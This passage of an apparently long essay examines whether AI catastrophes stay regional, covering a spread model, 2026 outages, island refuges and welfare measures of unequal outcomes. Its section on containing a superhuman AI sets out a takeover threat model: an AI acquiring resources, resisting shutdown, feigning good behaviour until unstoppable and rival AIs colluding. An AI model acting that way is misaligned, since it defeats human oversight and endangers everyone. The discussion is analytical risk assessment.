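| Economic collapse | Few foreign debts, little foreign trade | Bank losses, falling demand for imports |
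| War | Neutral neighbours, no nuclear weapons | Alliances, blocked trade routes, smoke from burning cities |
| Engineered disease | Early detection, closed borders, vaccines | Travellers who don't yet know they are ill |
| AI acting outside human control | Isolated hardware, scarce compute, defenders' own AI | Copies running in other countries, people whom the AI pays or deceives |

Some links between regions both spread harm and help with recovery. In April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal failed together. Automatic devices cut the lines to France, which kept nearly all of its power. Electricity from France and Morocco later helped restart the Spanish grid.

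A group that used AI to seize a small state would at first control only that state's police, army and treasury. If the state led the world in AI, the group could try to dominate other countries too.

Some economic collapses spread much further than others. Argentina's collapse in 2001 contributed to a banking crisis in Uruguay but did little damage elsewhere, while American mortgage losses in 2008 led to a recession across much of the world. The United States bought far more from other countries than Argentina did, and foreign banks held many of its bad debts. A sudden fall in American spending on AI would quickly hurt exporters such as Taiwan.

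A preventive war over AI could harm countries that had no part in it, especially if it became nuclear. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities may send smoke into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. The smoke would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. But the effects could vary greatly between regions, according to *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, and in some climate models Australia and New Zealand suffer less than the northern continents.

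### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists use a number called R for the average number of people each patient infects. The same idea works for regions. Suppose that a catastrophe strikes one region, and that each stricken region passes the harm to R others on average. The first region passes it to R regions, those pass it to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first region, is

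1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The expected total is 2 regions if R is 0.5, and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit and the catastrophe may go global.

R depends on how many links a region has and how likely each one is to pass on the harm. If each region has six partners that the catastrophe hasn't reached yet, and a 15 percent chance of passing the harm to each, R is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. If better defences cut the chance to 10 percent, R falls to 0.6 and the expected total falls from 10 regions to 2.5. Modest improvements in defences can prevent a lot of damage when R is just below 1.

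Chance also affects how far the harm spreads. With R at 0.9, the probability that all six partners escape is 0.85 to the power of six, or about 38 percent, so many catastrophes would never leave the first region. The average of 10 comes largely from a few that spread very widely. If the probability of passing the harm to each partner were 25 percent, R would be 1.5, but the chain would still die out by chance about a third of the time.

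Denser trade, faster travel and common suppliers raise R. Stockpiles, quarantines and the ability to disconnect lower it. Fast repair also lowers it, because a damaged region then has less time to pass on the harm. Suppose a damaged region has a 3 percent chance each week of passing the harm to each of six partners. If repairs take five weeks, R is about 0.85. If they take ten weeks, R is about 1.6, and the same initial failure could spread worldwide.

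The model assumes that there are always new regions to strike, so it exaggerates the later stages of a large catastrophe. It also treats R as fixed, although governments that see a disaster coming may close borders or shut down networks. And an average hides the importance of particular places. A blackout in Malawi would have little effect on other countries' economies, but a long blackout in Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply of leading AI chips.

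The most serious weakness is that harm may not spread from region to region at all. A flaw in shared software could strike many regions at once, and a low R would then do little to keep the harm contained. If R is 0.5 and the flaw strikes eight regions at the start, the expected total is 16 regions, compared with 2 if it strikes only one.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November 2026 made many people suspect a common cause. Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11. Two days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on November 16, and Apple, the Marriott hotel chain and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems the next day.

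*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a link between the failures or of a cyberattack. Most of the failures had ordinary explanations. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and JPMorgan blamed a software bug. The FAA's trouble began when workers replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a site in Arkansas, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). The work flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system.

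The FAA grounded flights only in the United States, because other countries run their own air traffic control, while Microsoft's defect disrupted work in the many countries around the world where customers rely on its servers. How far each failure spread depended on who shared the system much more than on distance.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's problem. The agency said an internal network had slowed during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not restarted properly after staff installed urgent security patches for PHP, a programming language.

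PHP is an example of a weakness that regions share. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that by some estimates more than 70 percent of websites use it. AI-assisted reviews drew attention to two critical flaws in PHP, and the PHP Foundation released emergency patches on October 21. Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline that day. The security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch, partly because the foundation no longer updates older versions. Attackers can also study a published patch to work out what the flaw was.

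### Do islands and closed borders work?

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, have studied whether islands could preserve a technological society through a global disaster. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (2022), they judged Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu most likely to cope with a sudden loss of sunlight. They also warned that New Zealand could break down rapidly if trade stopped, because its energy supply is precarious and it can't make some essential components. Even an island with plenty of food may therefore be unable to repair the machines that process and deliver it.

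For pandemics, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combined 14 existing indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58. These scores rank possible refuges but don't estimate a country's chance of survival.

Some islands have kept out a deadly disease before. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, strict quarantine of ships delayed or excluded the virus in at least four South Pacific jurisdictions, including American Samoa, according to *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

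COVID-19 provides much more data. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 jurisdictions in 2020 and 2021. Islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. The five places that had explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) had, on average, slightly fewer deaths than normal.

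Longer border closures were associated with lower mortality on islands but not elsewhere. This doesn't prove that the closures saved lives, because well-run governments may explain part of the association. It weakened when Boyd and colleagues controlled for government corruption in an analysis of a smaller sample.

*Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* found no significant fall in the rate of new cases after borders closed, even on islands. Its island sample was small, and it measured new cases, while Boyd and colleagues measured deaths over two years. The two findings could both be right, because closing borders does little if the virus is already spreading inside the country but may help a government that has eliminated local cases keep new ones out.

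A worse disease would make closing borders more worthwhile and more urgent. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* calculated that the benefits of closure could exceed the costs in a very severe pandemic, if closure had some chance of working. But *Small islands and pandemic influenza* found that few islands could keep influenza out just by cutting the number of travellers, so most would also need measures such as screening and quarantine. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, noted that researchers had barely studied how quickly an island could close its borders. If attackers released an engineered disease in several airports at once, a delay of a few days might be too long.

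Closed borders also don't stop harmful software. New Zealand could turn away every ship and plane while attackers abroad shut down its power grid through undersea internet cables. It could cut the cables, but its banks and companies would then lose the foreign services they rely on.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, pandemics, solar storms and large cyberattacks, and concluded that nowhere is resilient against all of them. Australia did best overall but would still need continued trade. The review didn't consider AI as a separate hazard. Its country comparison is only illustrative, because it counts how often a country came up in the literature or fitted the review's list of protective factors. A small group of researchers, including Boyd, a co-author of the review, has written many of the papers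 on Australia and New Zealand.

### Who gets protected first?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, lets them find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company added about 150 more organisations.

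The new partners are based in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14, which came from an unnamed source. India is the only one of the 14 that isn't a high-income country, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

The protection extends beyond those on the list, because many of the partners make software that organisations all over the world use. If one of them fixes a flaw in Germany, a hospital in Malawi is protected from that flaw too once it installs the update. But nobody in the programme is likely to check a payroll system that a local firm wrote for Malawi's government.

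Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. That work takes skilled staff. A ministry with two technicians and ten-year-old servers may be unable to install a free patch without breaking something else. If attackers get in, the repairs will take longer too, and slow repairs can push R above 1, as in the weekly example. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to help poor ones patch and repair their systems, at least where a failure in the poor country could spread.

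The organisations with access are a tiny minority even in rich countries. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. In June, it expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse, and six months have now passed.

Foreign defenders can also lose access to a model without warning. In June, the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, but a later one could cover a model that a foreign electricity company relies on to defend itself.

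### Are less digital societies safer?

Jehn and colleagues found that low reliance on digital technology was one of the main things that protected societies against a widespread loss of infrastructure. A cyberattack wouldn't cut off water to a village that uses a hand pump. When Russian attacks disrupted the digital controls of Ukraine's power grid, its operators could switch to manual control, which is harder with more modern grids. Farmers who use little fertiliser or pesticide would also probably produce about as much food as before if industry collapsed.

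The richest regions could suffer most from some AI catastrophes, such as those caused by cyberattacks. A city where machines do nearly all the work would have few people who remembered how to do it without them.

Poor countries can still depend on technology. Millions of Kenyans pay for food and transport by phone, and many never had a bank account to fall back on. Countries that import their fuel and medicine can run short because of a failure thousands of miles away. Having few computers also doesn't protect anyone from disease. Jehn and colleagues, using an index of health security, describe African countries as highly vulnerable to pandemics.

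Rich countries can copy some of the advantages of older technology if they are willing to pay. A power company can keep manual switches and train people to use them, or wire its controls so that nobody can change them remotely. Competition will tend to discourage this, because the backup staff cost money every year and may never be needed.

### Could anyone contain a superhuman AI?

An AI pursuing its own goals could study each barrier to its spread and look for a way around it, which viruses and power failures can't do. This is why many people who accept that other AI disasters could stay local think that losing control of a superhuman AI would cause a global one.

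Their strongest argument draws on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and hard to achieve after someone has switched you off. An AI with an open-ended goal would therefore have reasons to acquire chips, power and money, and to prevent people from stopping it. People in any country might try to stop it, for instance by attacking its data centres or building a rival AI, so it would have a reason to disempower everyone, including people far from where it started. If it were much better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, borders and oceans would not stop it for long.

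Remote places would have no special protection. Australia's distance from other countries helps it in a pandemic, but its minerals and sunny deserts could make it a better site for an AI's factories and solar farms. The AI might also harm distant regions as a side effect, for example by running so much industry that it changed the climate.

The argument assumes that the AI's goal is open-ended. An AI with a limited goal might take over one company's computers and leave everyone else alone. The argument also assumes that the AI becomes far more capable than its opponents before they can respond, and that it can eventually run power stations and chip factories without human help. If it still needed human workers, it would have a reason to keep many of them alive and cooperative.

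One reply is that an escaped AI would be short of compute. Even if it secretly obtained computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, it would have less than 0.05 percent of the computing power Nvidia will produce in 2026, so its opponents could run far more AI than it could. This reply is persuasive if the AI has to hide on stolen or rented machines, but much weaker if it already runs its developer's largest data centres and nobody realises it is out of control. More efficient software would also let an AI do more with fewer chips.

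Another reply is that less capable systems would probably misbehave first, clumsily enough for someone to catch them, and governments could then tighten controls. Bostrom answers that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well until nobody could stop it. That would require every AI with such goals to wait for the right moment, and with many models in use, one might well act too soon.

But noticing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Greig reports that a security audit pointed to one of the two PHP flaws in 2024, but work on it stalled for months because every possible fix risked breaking something. Shutting down an AI that ran hospitals, banks and power grids would be a far harder decision, and a government might delay it for the same reason.

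Rival AI systems could also help contain a rogue AI. Other developers' models are usually close behind the leader's, so a single rogue AI might face many opponents of similar ability. They could search for its copies, fix the flaws it exploited and warn people it was trying to deceive. This defence would fail if an intelligence explosion put one system far ahead within weeks. It could also fail if the rivals shared a flaw because developers had trained them in similar ways, or if they cooperated with the rogue AI.

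These replies make it plausible that people could contain the first AI systems to escape control, especially if those systems are only slightly better than people at some tasks. They are much less reassuring about an AI that is far ahead of everyone and already controls a great deal of hardware.

Most countries could do little to contain such an AI themselves. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, and so are most of the people who could switch it off. Kenya's safety, for example, would depend largely on how well two foreign governments and a few companies controlled their AI systems.

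## How should a world with very unequal regional outcomes be judged?

If AI ruined one region and enriched another, people would disagree about whether the world had become better or worse, partly because they have different values. But even if they knew everyone's income, they could disagree about whether inequality had risen, because they might be measuring different things.

### Countries or people?

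Milanovic (2013), in *Global Income Inequality in Numbers*, distinguishes three ways to measure global inequality. The first compares countries' average incomes and counts every country equally, so Luxembourg matters as much as China. The second weights those averages by population. The third compares individuals' incomes regardless of country.

Unweighted and population-weighted measures of inequality between countries can move in opposite directions. Between about 1980 and 2000, rich countries on average grew faster than poor ones, so inequality rose when every country counted equally. But China and India, which were poor and had over a third of the world's people, grew quickly, so Milanovic's population-weighted measure fell. Both critics and defenders of globalisation could therefore cite a trend that supported their view.

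Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it. In *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020*, Milanovic (2024) estimates that the global Gini for individuals fell from 70 to 60 between about 2000 and 2018, even though absolute income gaps grew. China is now rich enough that its growth may soon start to increase global inequality. Development researchers Paul and Sumner find that the population-weighted Gini for countries stopped falling around 2015. Without China and India, it rises from about 55 in 1990 to over 62 in 2024.

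AI could revive the dispute over whether to weight countries by population when measuring inequality between them. If AI made India much richer and left fifty small, poor countries as they were, inequality would probably fall with weighting and rise without it.

National averages could also hide inequality within countries. Suppose that 1 billion people have incomes of $400,000 a year, 6 billion have $10,000 and 1 billion have $1,000, all adjusted for local prices. If every country contained the same mix of these groups, every national average would be $57,625, and both measures based on averages would show perfect equality, even though the Gini for individuals would be 76.

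The richest tenth of people in this patchwork receive 69 percent of all income, compared with 53 percent today (World Inequality Report 2026). The poorest half receive about 7 percent, compared with 8 percent today. The patchwork is therefore more unequal than the present world mainly because the richest tenth receive a larger share.

### Total and average well-being

The patchwork has almost twice the total income of a uniform world in which each of the 8 billion people has an income of $30,000. Its average income is also almost twice as high, because the two worlds have the same number of people.

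But an extra $1,000 does much more for someone on $1,000 than for someone on $400,000. A common way to allow for this is logarithmic utility, which assumes that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Every doubling of income then adds the same amount of well-being, whatever income a person starts from. To find the equal income that would give the same total well-being as the patchwork, we take the average of the logarithms and convert it back into dollars:

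(ln 400,000 + 6 × ln 10,000 + ln 1,000) / 8 = 9.38

The income whose logarithm is 9.38 is about $11,900, so the uniform world is far better by this measure. The Atkinson index, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, expresses the difference between this figure and average income as a share of the average:

1 − 11,900 / 57,625 = 0.79

In other words, if the patchwork's people shared their income equally, they could lose 79 percent of it without any loss of total well-being.

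The result depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, η (eta). If one person is twice as rich as another, an extra dollar is worth the same to both when η is 0, half as much to the richer person when η is 1 (logarithmic utility), and a quarter as much when η is 2. The patchwork's equal income is about $25,000 if η is 0.5 and $5,000 if η is 2. The uniform world is better whenever η is above about 0.4, so this conclusion doesn't require a strong assumption.

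The patchwork also has enough income to make everyone at least as rich as in the uniform world. Raising the 7 billion poorer people to $30,000 would cost $149 trillion a year, and the richest billion would still have $251,000 each. If these transfers were likely and didn't reduce output much, the patchwork would be the better world to aim for. Without them, most people would benefit little from its extra wealth.

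The best argument for adding up well-being is that it counts everyone's gains and losses equally. The main objection is that the total doesn't depend on who gets the well-being. A transfer that lowers a happy person's well-being by as much as it raises a miserable person's leaves the total unchanged.

Total and average well-being can rank outcomes differently when the number of people differs. The total can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, happier one. The best argument for using the average is that it avoids this conclusion. But the average can rise when the worst-off die. If the patchwork's poorest billion died, average income would rise to about $65,700. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that averaging over everyone who ever lives would also make the value of having a child today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

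### Priority, minimums and equality

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the usual formula, which adds up g(w) for each person, where w is the person's well-being and g is a curve that keeps rising but gets flatter. Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off even when benefits are measured in well-being, so their view differs from logarithmic utility, which concerns how much good a dollar does for someone.

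If w is the logarithm of income and g(w) is −e^(−w), each person's score is −1 divided by their income. The patchwork is then as good as a world where everyone has about $5,000. A utilitarian who thinks η is 2 would get the same figure and agree about every other comparison, but for different reasons.

The best argument for prioritarianism is that it explains why helping the worst off seems more urgent, while still counting gains to everyone else. Its main difficulty comes from risk. Suppose one policy is a gamble in which AI will transform one of two regions, each with an even chance, leaving people there with a well-being of 80 and people in the other region with 20. The alternative gives everyone 49 for certain. The gamble gives each person an expected well-being of 50, so everyone has reason to prefer it. But a prioritarian who judges final outcomes may choose 49 for everyone. If g is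 the square root, for example, the gamble scores 13.4 and the certain outcome scores 14. Some prioritarians avoid this by applying g to each person's expected well-being instead, but they then have to ignore the certainty that somebody will end up at 20.

Maximin ranks worlds by how well off their worst-off people are. It appeals to those who think the people at the bottom have the strongest complaint. It ranks the uniform world, where the minimum is $30,000, above the patchwork, where the minimum is $1,000. But it would also rank a world where everyone had $1,001 above the patchwork. A refinement called leximin compares the next-worst-off people when the worst off are tied. It still puts a tiny benefit to one person ahead of huge benefits to any number of people who are slightly better off. In the encyclopedia's example, one man has a serious illness and headaches, and thousands of others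 have only the illness. Leximin ranks keeping his headaches from getting slightly worse above curing the others.

Sufficientarians care most about whether people have enough. This fits the common feeling that hunger is urgent and that the gap between millionaires and billionaires isn't. If "enough" means $15,000, 7 billion people in the patchwork fall short and nobody in the uniform world does. The main problem is the threshold. If people below it get absolute priority, helping someone just below it matters more than any benefit to people just above it. Lowering the threshold from $15,000 to $5,000 would also cut the number of people who fall short from 7 billion to 1 billion without making anyone better off.

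Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Their best argument is fairness, since nobody chooses to be born in a region that AI doesn't benefit. A common way to favour equality is to weight people by rank, with the largest weight for the worst off. This can make the value of a change depend on people it doesn't affect, so a government would need to know how well off they were before it could judge a policy. Suppose the worst-off of three regions has a weight of 3, the middle one 2 and the best-off one 1. A policy that raises one region's well-being from 50 to 54 and lowers another's from 100 to 90 is an improvement if the third, unaffected region is at 70, but makes things worse if that region is at 10.

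### Would it be better if nobody got rich?

Suppose the richest billion people in the patchwork had stayed at $10,000. Nobody in this "held-back" world is better off than in the patchwork, and those billion people are much worse off.

| Measure | Patchwork | Uniform | Held-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $57,625 | $30,000 | $8,875 |
| Equal income, logarithmic utility | $11,900 | $30,000 | $7,500 |
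| Equal income, prioritarian example | $5,000 | $30,000 | $4,700 |
| Lowest income | $1,000 | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| People below $15,000 | 7 billion | 0 | 8 billion |
| Gini coefficient | 76 | 0 | 11 |

The held-back world is much more equal than the patchwork, so egalitarians have to say it is better in at least one way. Many people find it absurd that a change could be good in any way if it helped nobody. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

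Hausman (2014) points out that egalitarians don't have to prefer the held-back world overall, because they can also value well-being and conclude that the lost income matters more. Temkin (2003), in *Equality, priority or what*, argues that giving priority to the worse off is no substitute for caring about equality. Prioritarians may also face the levelling-down objection. *Prioritarianism* (2014), a survey in Philosophy Compass, reports an argument by Persson that levelling down raises the average moral value of the benefits that remain, because it removes the ones that matter least. But prioritarians add up the value of benefits rather than averaging it, so they can reply that a higher average isn't an improvement.

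The objection is a good reason not to hold back a rich region merely to make the world more equal. It is much weaker if the rich region's growth hurts others, for example by lowering the price of their exports or enabling the region to threaten them. Holding the region back would then benefit somebody, so it could be justified without valuing equality for its own sake.

### Turning lost growth into lives

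Coefficient Giving estimates that a ten-year delay in adopting AI would reduce welfare in poor countries as much as 1.86 billion deaths would. The figure expresses lost income as an equivalent number of deaths, and nobody in the model dies from the delay.

The conversion starts with the Coefficient Giving dollar (CG$), the benefit of one extra dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains that the organisation assumes logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar is worth CG$100 to someone who earns $500 a year. Raising anyone's income by 1 percent for a year is therefore worth about CG$500. A year of healthy life is worth CG$100,000, and Latham-Proença counts 33 such years per life, or CG$3.3 million.

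By year 25 in the central scenario, immediate adoption would have made people in poor countries about five times as rich as late adoption does. That is a difference of 1.6 in log income, worth CG$80,000 per person per year, or four-fifths of a healthy year. Over 25 years, for a population that starts at 5.4 billion, the loss totals CG$6.14 quadrillion. At CG$3.3 million per life, this is equivalent to 1.86 billion lives. Cutting the delay from ten years to nine would reduce the loss by CG$381 trillion, equivalent to about 115 million lives.

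The number of lives equivalent to a loss of income depends heavily on the value placed on a healthy year of life. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for one, or CG$25,000 to CG$500,000. The same loss of income would be equivalent to 7.4 billion lives at the lowest value and about 370 million at the highest. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, doubled its value from $50,000 to $100,000 after reviewing the evidence, and admitted that any exact choice seemed "fairly arbitrary".

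Logarithmic utility also matters. Here is what doubling someone's income for a year is worth under different assumptions:

| Doubling | η = 0 | η = 1 (logarithmic) | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 to $10,000 | CG$5,000 | CG$34,700 | CG$250,000 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | CG$50,000 | CG$34,700 | CG$25,000 |

Incomes in Latham-Proença's model are below $50,000 for most of the 25 years, so a higher η increases the loss from the delay. Setting η to 2 would more than triple the total loss, while setting it to 0 would roughly halve it. A higher η would also change which poor countries get help first. *We should value income doublings equally* calculates that with η at 1.87, doubling an income in Malawi would count 75 times as much as doubling one in the United States and almost twice as much as doubling one in Ethiopia.

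The loss is enormous under all these assumptions, as long as AI brings very fast growth. If machines took over only half the tasks people do now, Latham-Proença's estimate would fall from 1.86 billion lives to about 690 million.

The baseline matters at least as much as η because it determines whether late adoption counts as a loss or a gain. The 1.86 billion figure is a loss relative to immediate adoption, which no policy could achieve. Late adoption is a gain of about CG$83,000 per person in year 25 compared with today's income, and about CG$52,000 compared with ordinary growth of 2.5 percent a year and no AI boom.

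Coefficient Giving acknowledges this and uses the comparison to argue for faster adoption. The figure of 115 million lives per year of faster adoption is more useful for that argument, because a government or donor could plausibly shorten a delay by a year. Neither figure is evidence that the world would be better off without AI.

The model also treats all 5.4 billion people as having the average income. If half of them had $1,000 and half had $43,000, the average would be $22,000, but with logarithmic utility their total well-being would be the same as if everyone had about $6,600. Faster adoption that made only the richer half richer would do less good than the rise in average income suggests.

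### What income leaves out

Health could change the ranking of the patchwork and the uniform world. With logarithmic utility, the uniform world's advantage is 0.93 units of log income per person per year, or about 65 units over a 70-year life. Coefficient Giving values a healthy year at 2 units, so the patchwork would match the uniform world if its richest region developed and shared treatments that gave everyone on Earth another 32 healthy years. That would be an extraordinary medical achievement, but people who expect transformative AI often expect achievements of that kind.

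Public services can matter as much as private income. The World Inequality Report's *Executive Summary* (2026) puts education spending in sub-Saharan Africa at around €200 per child. An excellent free AI tutor could improve a child's life there considerably without appearing in her family's income.

Freedom is harder to measure on the same scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) separates distributive equality, which concerns how much each person has, from relational equality, which concerns whether people can relate as equals, without domination or hierarchy. A country where everyone has $10,000 may be independent, or its people may live in fear that the richest region will switch off their AI. *Equality's Demands Are Reasonable* defends both kinds of equality but describes equality of well-being as more appealing.

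The uniform world could fail badly on relational equality. If one government ruled all 8 billion people and watched everything they did, they would not be its equals, even if they all had the same income. Someone might reasonably prefer living on $10,000 in a free country to living under that government.

People also judge their incomes by what others have, and Milanovic argues that foreigners' incomes enter this comparison as people learn more about how foreigners live. If a farmer with an income of $10,000 feels poorer because she sees people with incomes of $400,000 on her phone every day, their wealth makes her life worse even if it takes nothing from her. A world where nobody got rich would then be better for her, and the levelling-down objection would be somewhat weaker. But it would be odd to tell the rich region to give up cures and comforts mainly to spare others' envy.

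The right to migrate could matter more than any of this. Milanovic calls the extra income people get from citizenship of a rich country the "citizenship premium". In 2018, price-adjusted median income in the rich core countries was more than eight times that in the poor periphery (excluding China). In the patchwork, the richest group has 40 times the income of the middle one and 400 times that of the poorest. If anyone could move, these gaps would be much easier to defend, because people's birthplace would no longer determine how they lived.

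Migration can also make regional averages misleading. Suppose that 100 million people earning $10,000 move to the rich region and earn $100,000 there, without affecting anyone else's income. The rich region's average falls from $400,000 to about $373,000, even though the migrants are richer and nobody is poorer. A government that judged itself by its region's average income might keep them out.

### Can one region's success make up for another's ruin?

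In the hypothetical patchwork world, everyone starts with an income of $10,000. AI then ruins a region of a billion people, whose incomes fall to $1,000, and raises another billion people's incomes to $400,000.

A total utilitarian with logarithmic utility would call this an improvement. The ruined region's people lose a factor of ten in income and the other region's gain a factor of 40, so the patchwork is equivalent to everyone having $11,900 instead of $10,000. A prioritarian who scores people by −1 divided by income would call it a disaster, equivalent to everyone's income falling from $10,000 to $5,000. Judging the patchwork worse than the original world doesn't require an extreme view, since it follows once η, or an equivalent amount of priority for the worse off, rises above about 1.16.

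Utilitarians claim only that the gains elsewhere are larger than the losses of people in the ruined regions, not that those people have been compensated. The philosopher John Rawls objected that this reasoning treats separate people as if they were one person, who might sensibly accept pain now for pleasure later.

Suffering-focused views give special weight to preventing misery. The strongest versions hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so one region's wealth could not compensate for starvation or torture in the ruined region. These views fit the common intuition that it would be wrong to torture one person to entertain a billion. But in 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that someone who cared only about preventing suffering should want to destroy the world painlessly if they could. Most people who hold suffering-focused views reject that conclusion,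 usually by giving some weight to other values.

### Survivors and the long-run future

If AI destroyed every region but one, the survivors could still have descendants for a very long time. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction would end human history.

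If civilisation could last another 10,000 centuries, with 8 billion people living in each, extinction would prevent 80 trillion future lives. A total utilitarian who thought those lives would be good would consider that loss 80,000 times as bad as the deaths of a billion people, assuming the rest of the world recovered. By this reasoning, letting a region of a billion people die would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. Many people find that conclusion monstrous, especially since nobody can measure such small changes in risk.

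Survival in a single region would preserve humanity's prospects only if the survivors could rebuild and wanted a good future. That region might lack chip factories, or it might be a dictatorship kept in power by AI. Either condition, if permanent, would fit Bostrom's definition of an existential risk.

A prioritarian would also count future people, but if their lives were going to be very good, benefits to them would matter less than equal benefits to people in a ruined region now. With 80 trillion future lives at stake, the total benefit to future people could still outweigh the extra priority given to people in that region. Suffering-focused thinkers could judge a civilisation's survival to be worse than its extinction if it spread to other planets and created vast numbers of suffering minds, human or artificial.

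Variety between regions can reduce the chance that all of them fail. In the earlier example of three regions, independent risks made the loss of all three a hundred times less likely than shared risks did, without changing the expected number of failures. Someone who only adds up the well-being of people alive now, with or without extra priority for the worse off, would therefore have no preference between independent and shared risks. Someone who cares about the long-run future should strongly prefer independent risks. An egalitarian has a reason to prefer shared risks, because regions that succeed or fail together stay equal, even when they all fail.

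But variety among regions insures only against disasters that stay in one region. If ten regions each develop advanced AI in their own way, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills everyone, the total risk is about 9.6 percent. A single careful developer might be much safer. Variety also gives little protection if regions that look different all run the same AI model.

The insurance argument doesn't justify leaving anyone poor, either. The insurance comes from regions having different institutions and AI systems and being able to manage without each other for a while, and all of them could have incomes of $30,000 a person. A region with an income of $1,000 a person would probably be bad insurance, because it would struggle to rebuild a technological civilisation if the others collapsed.
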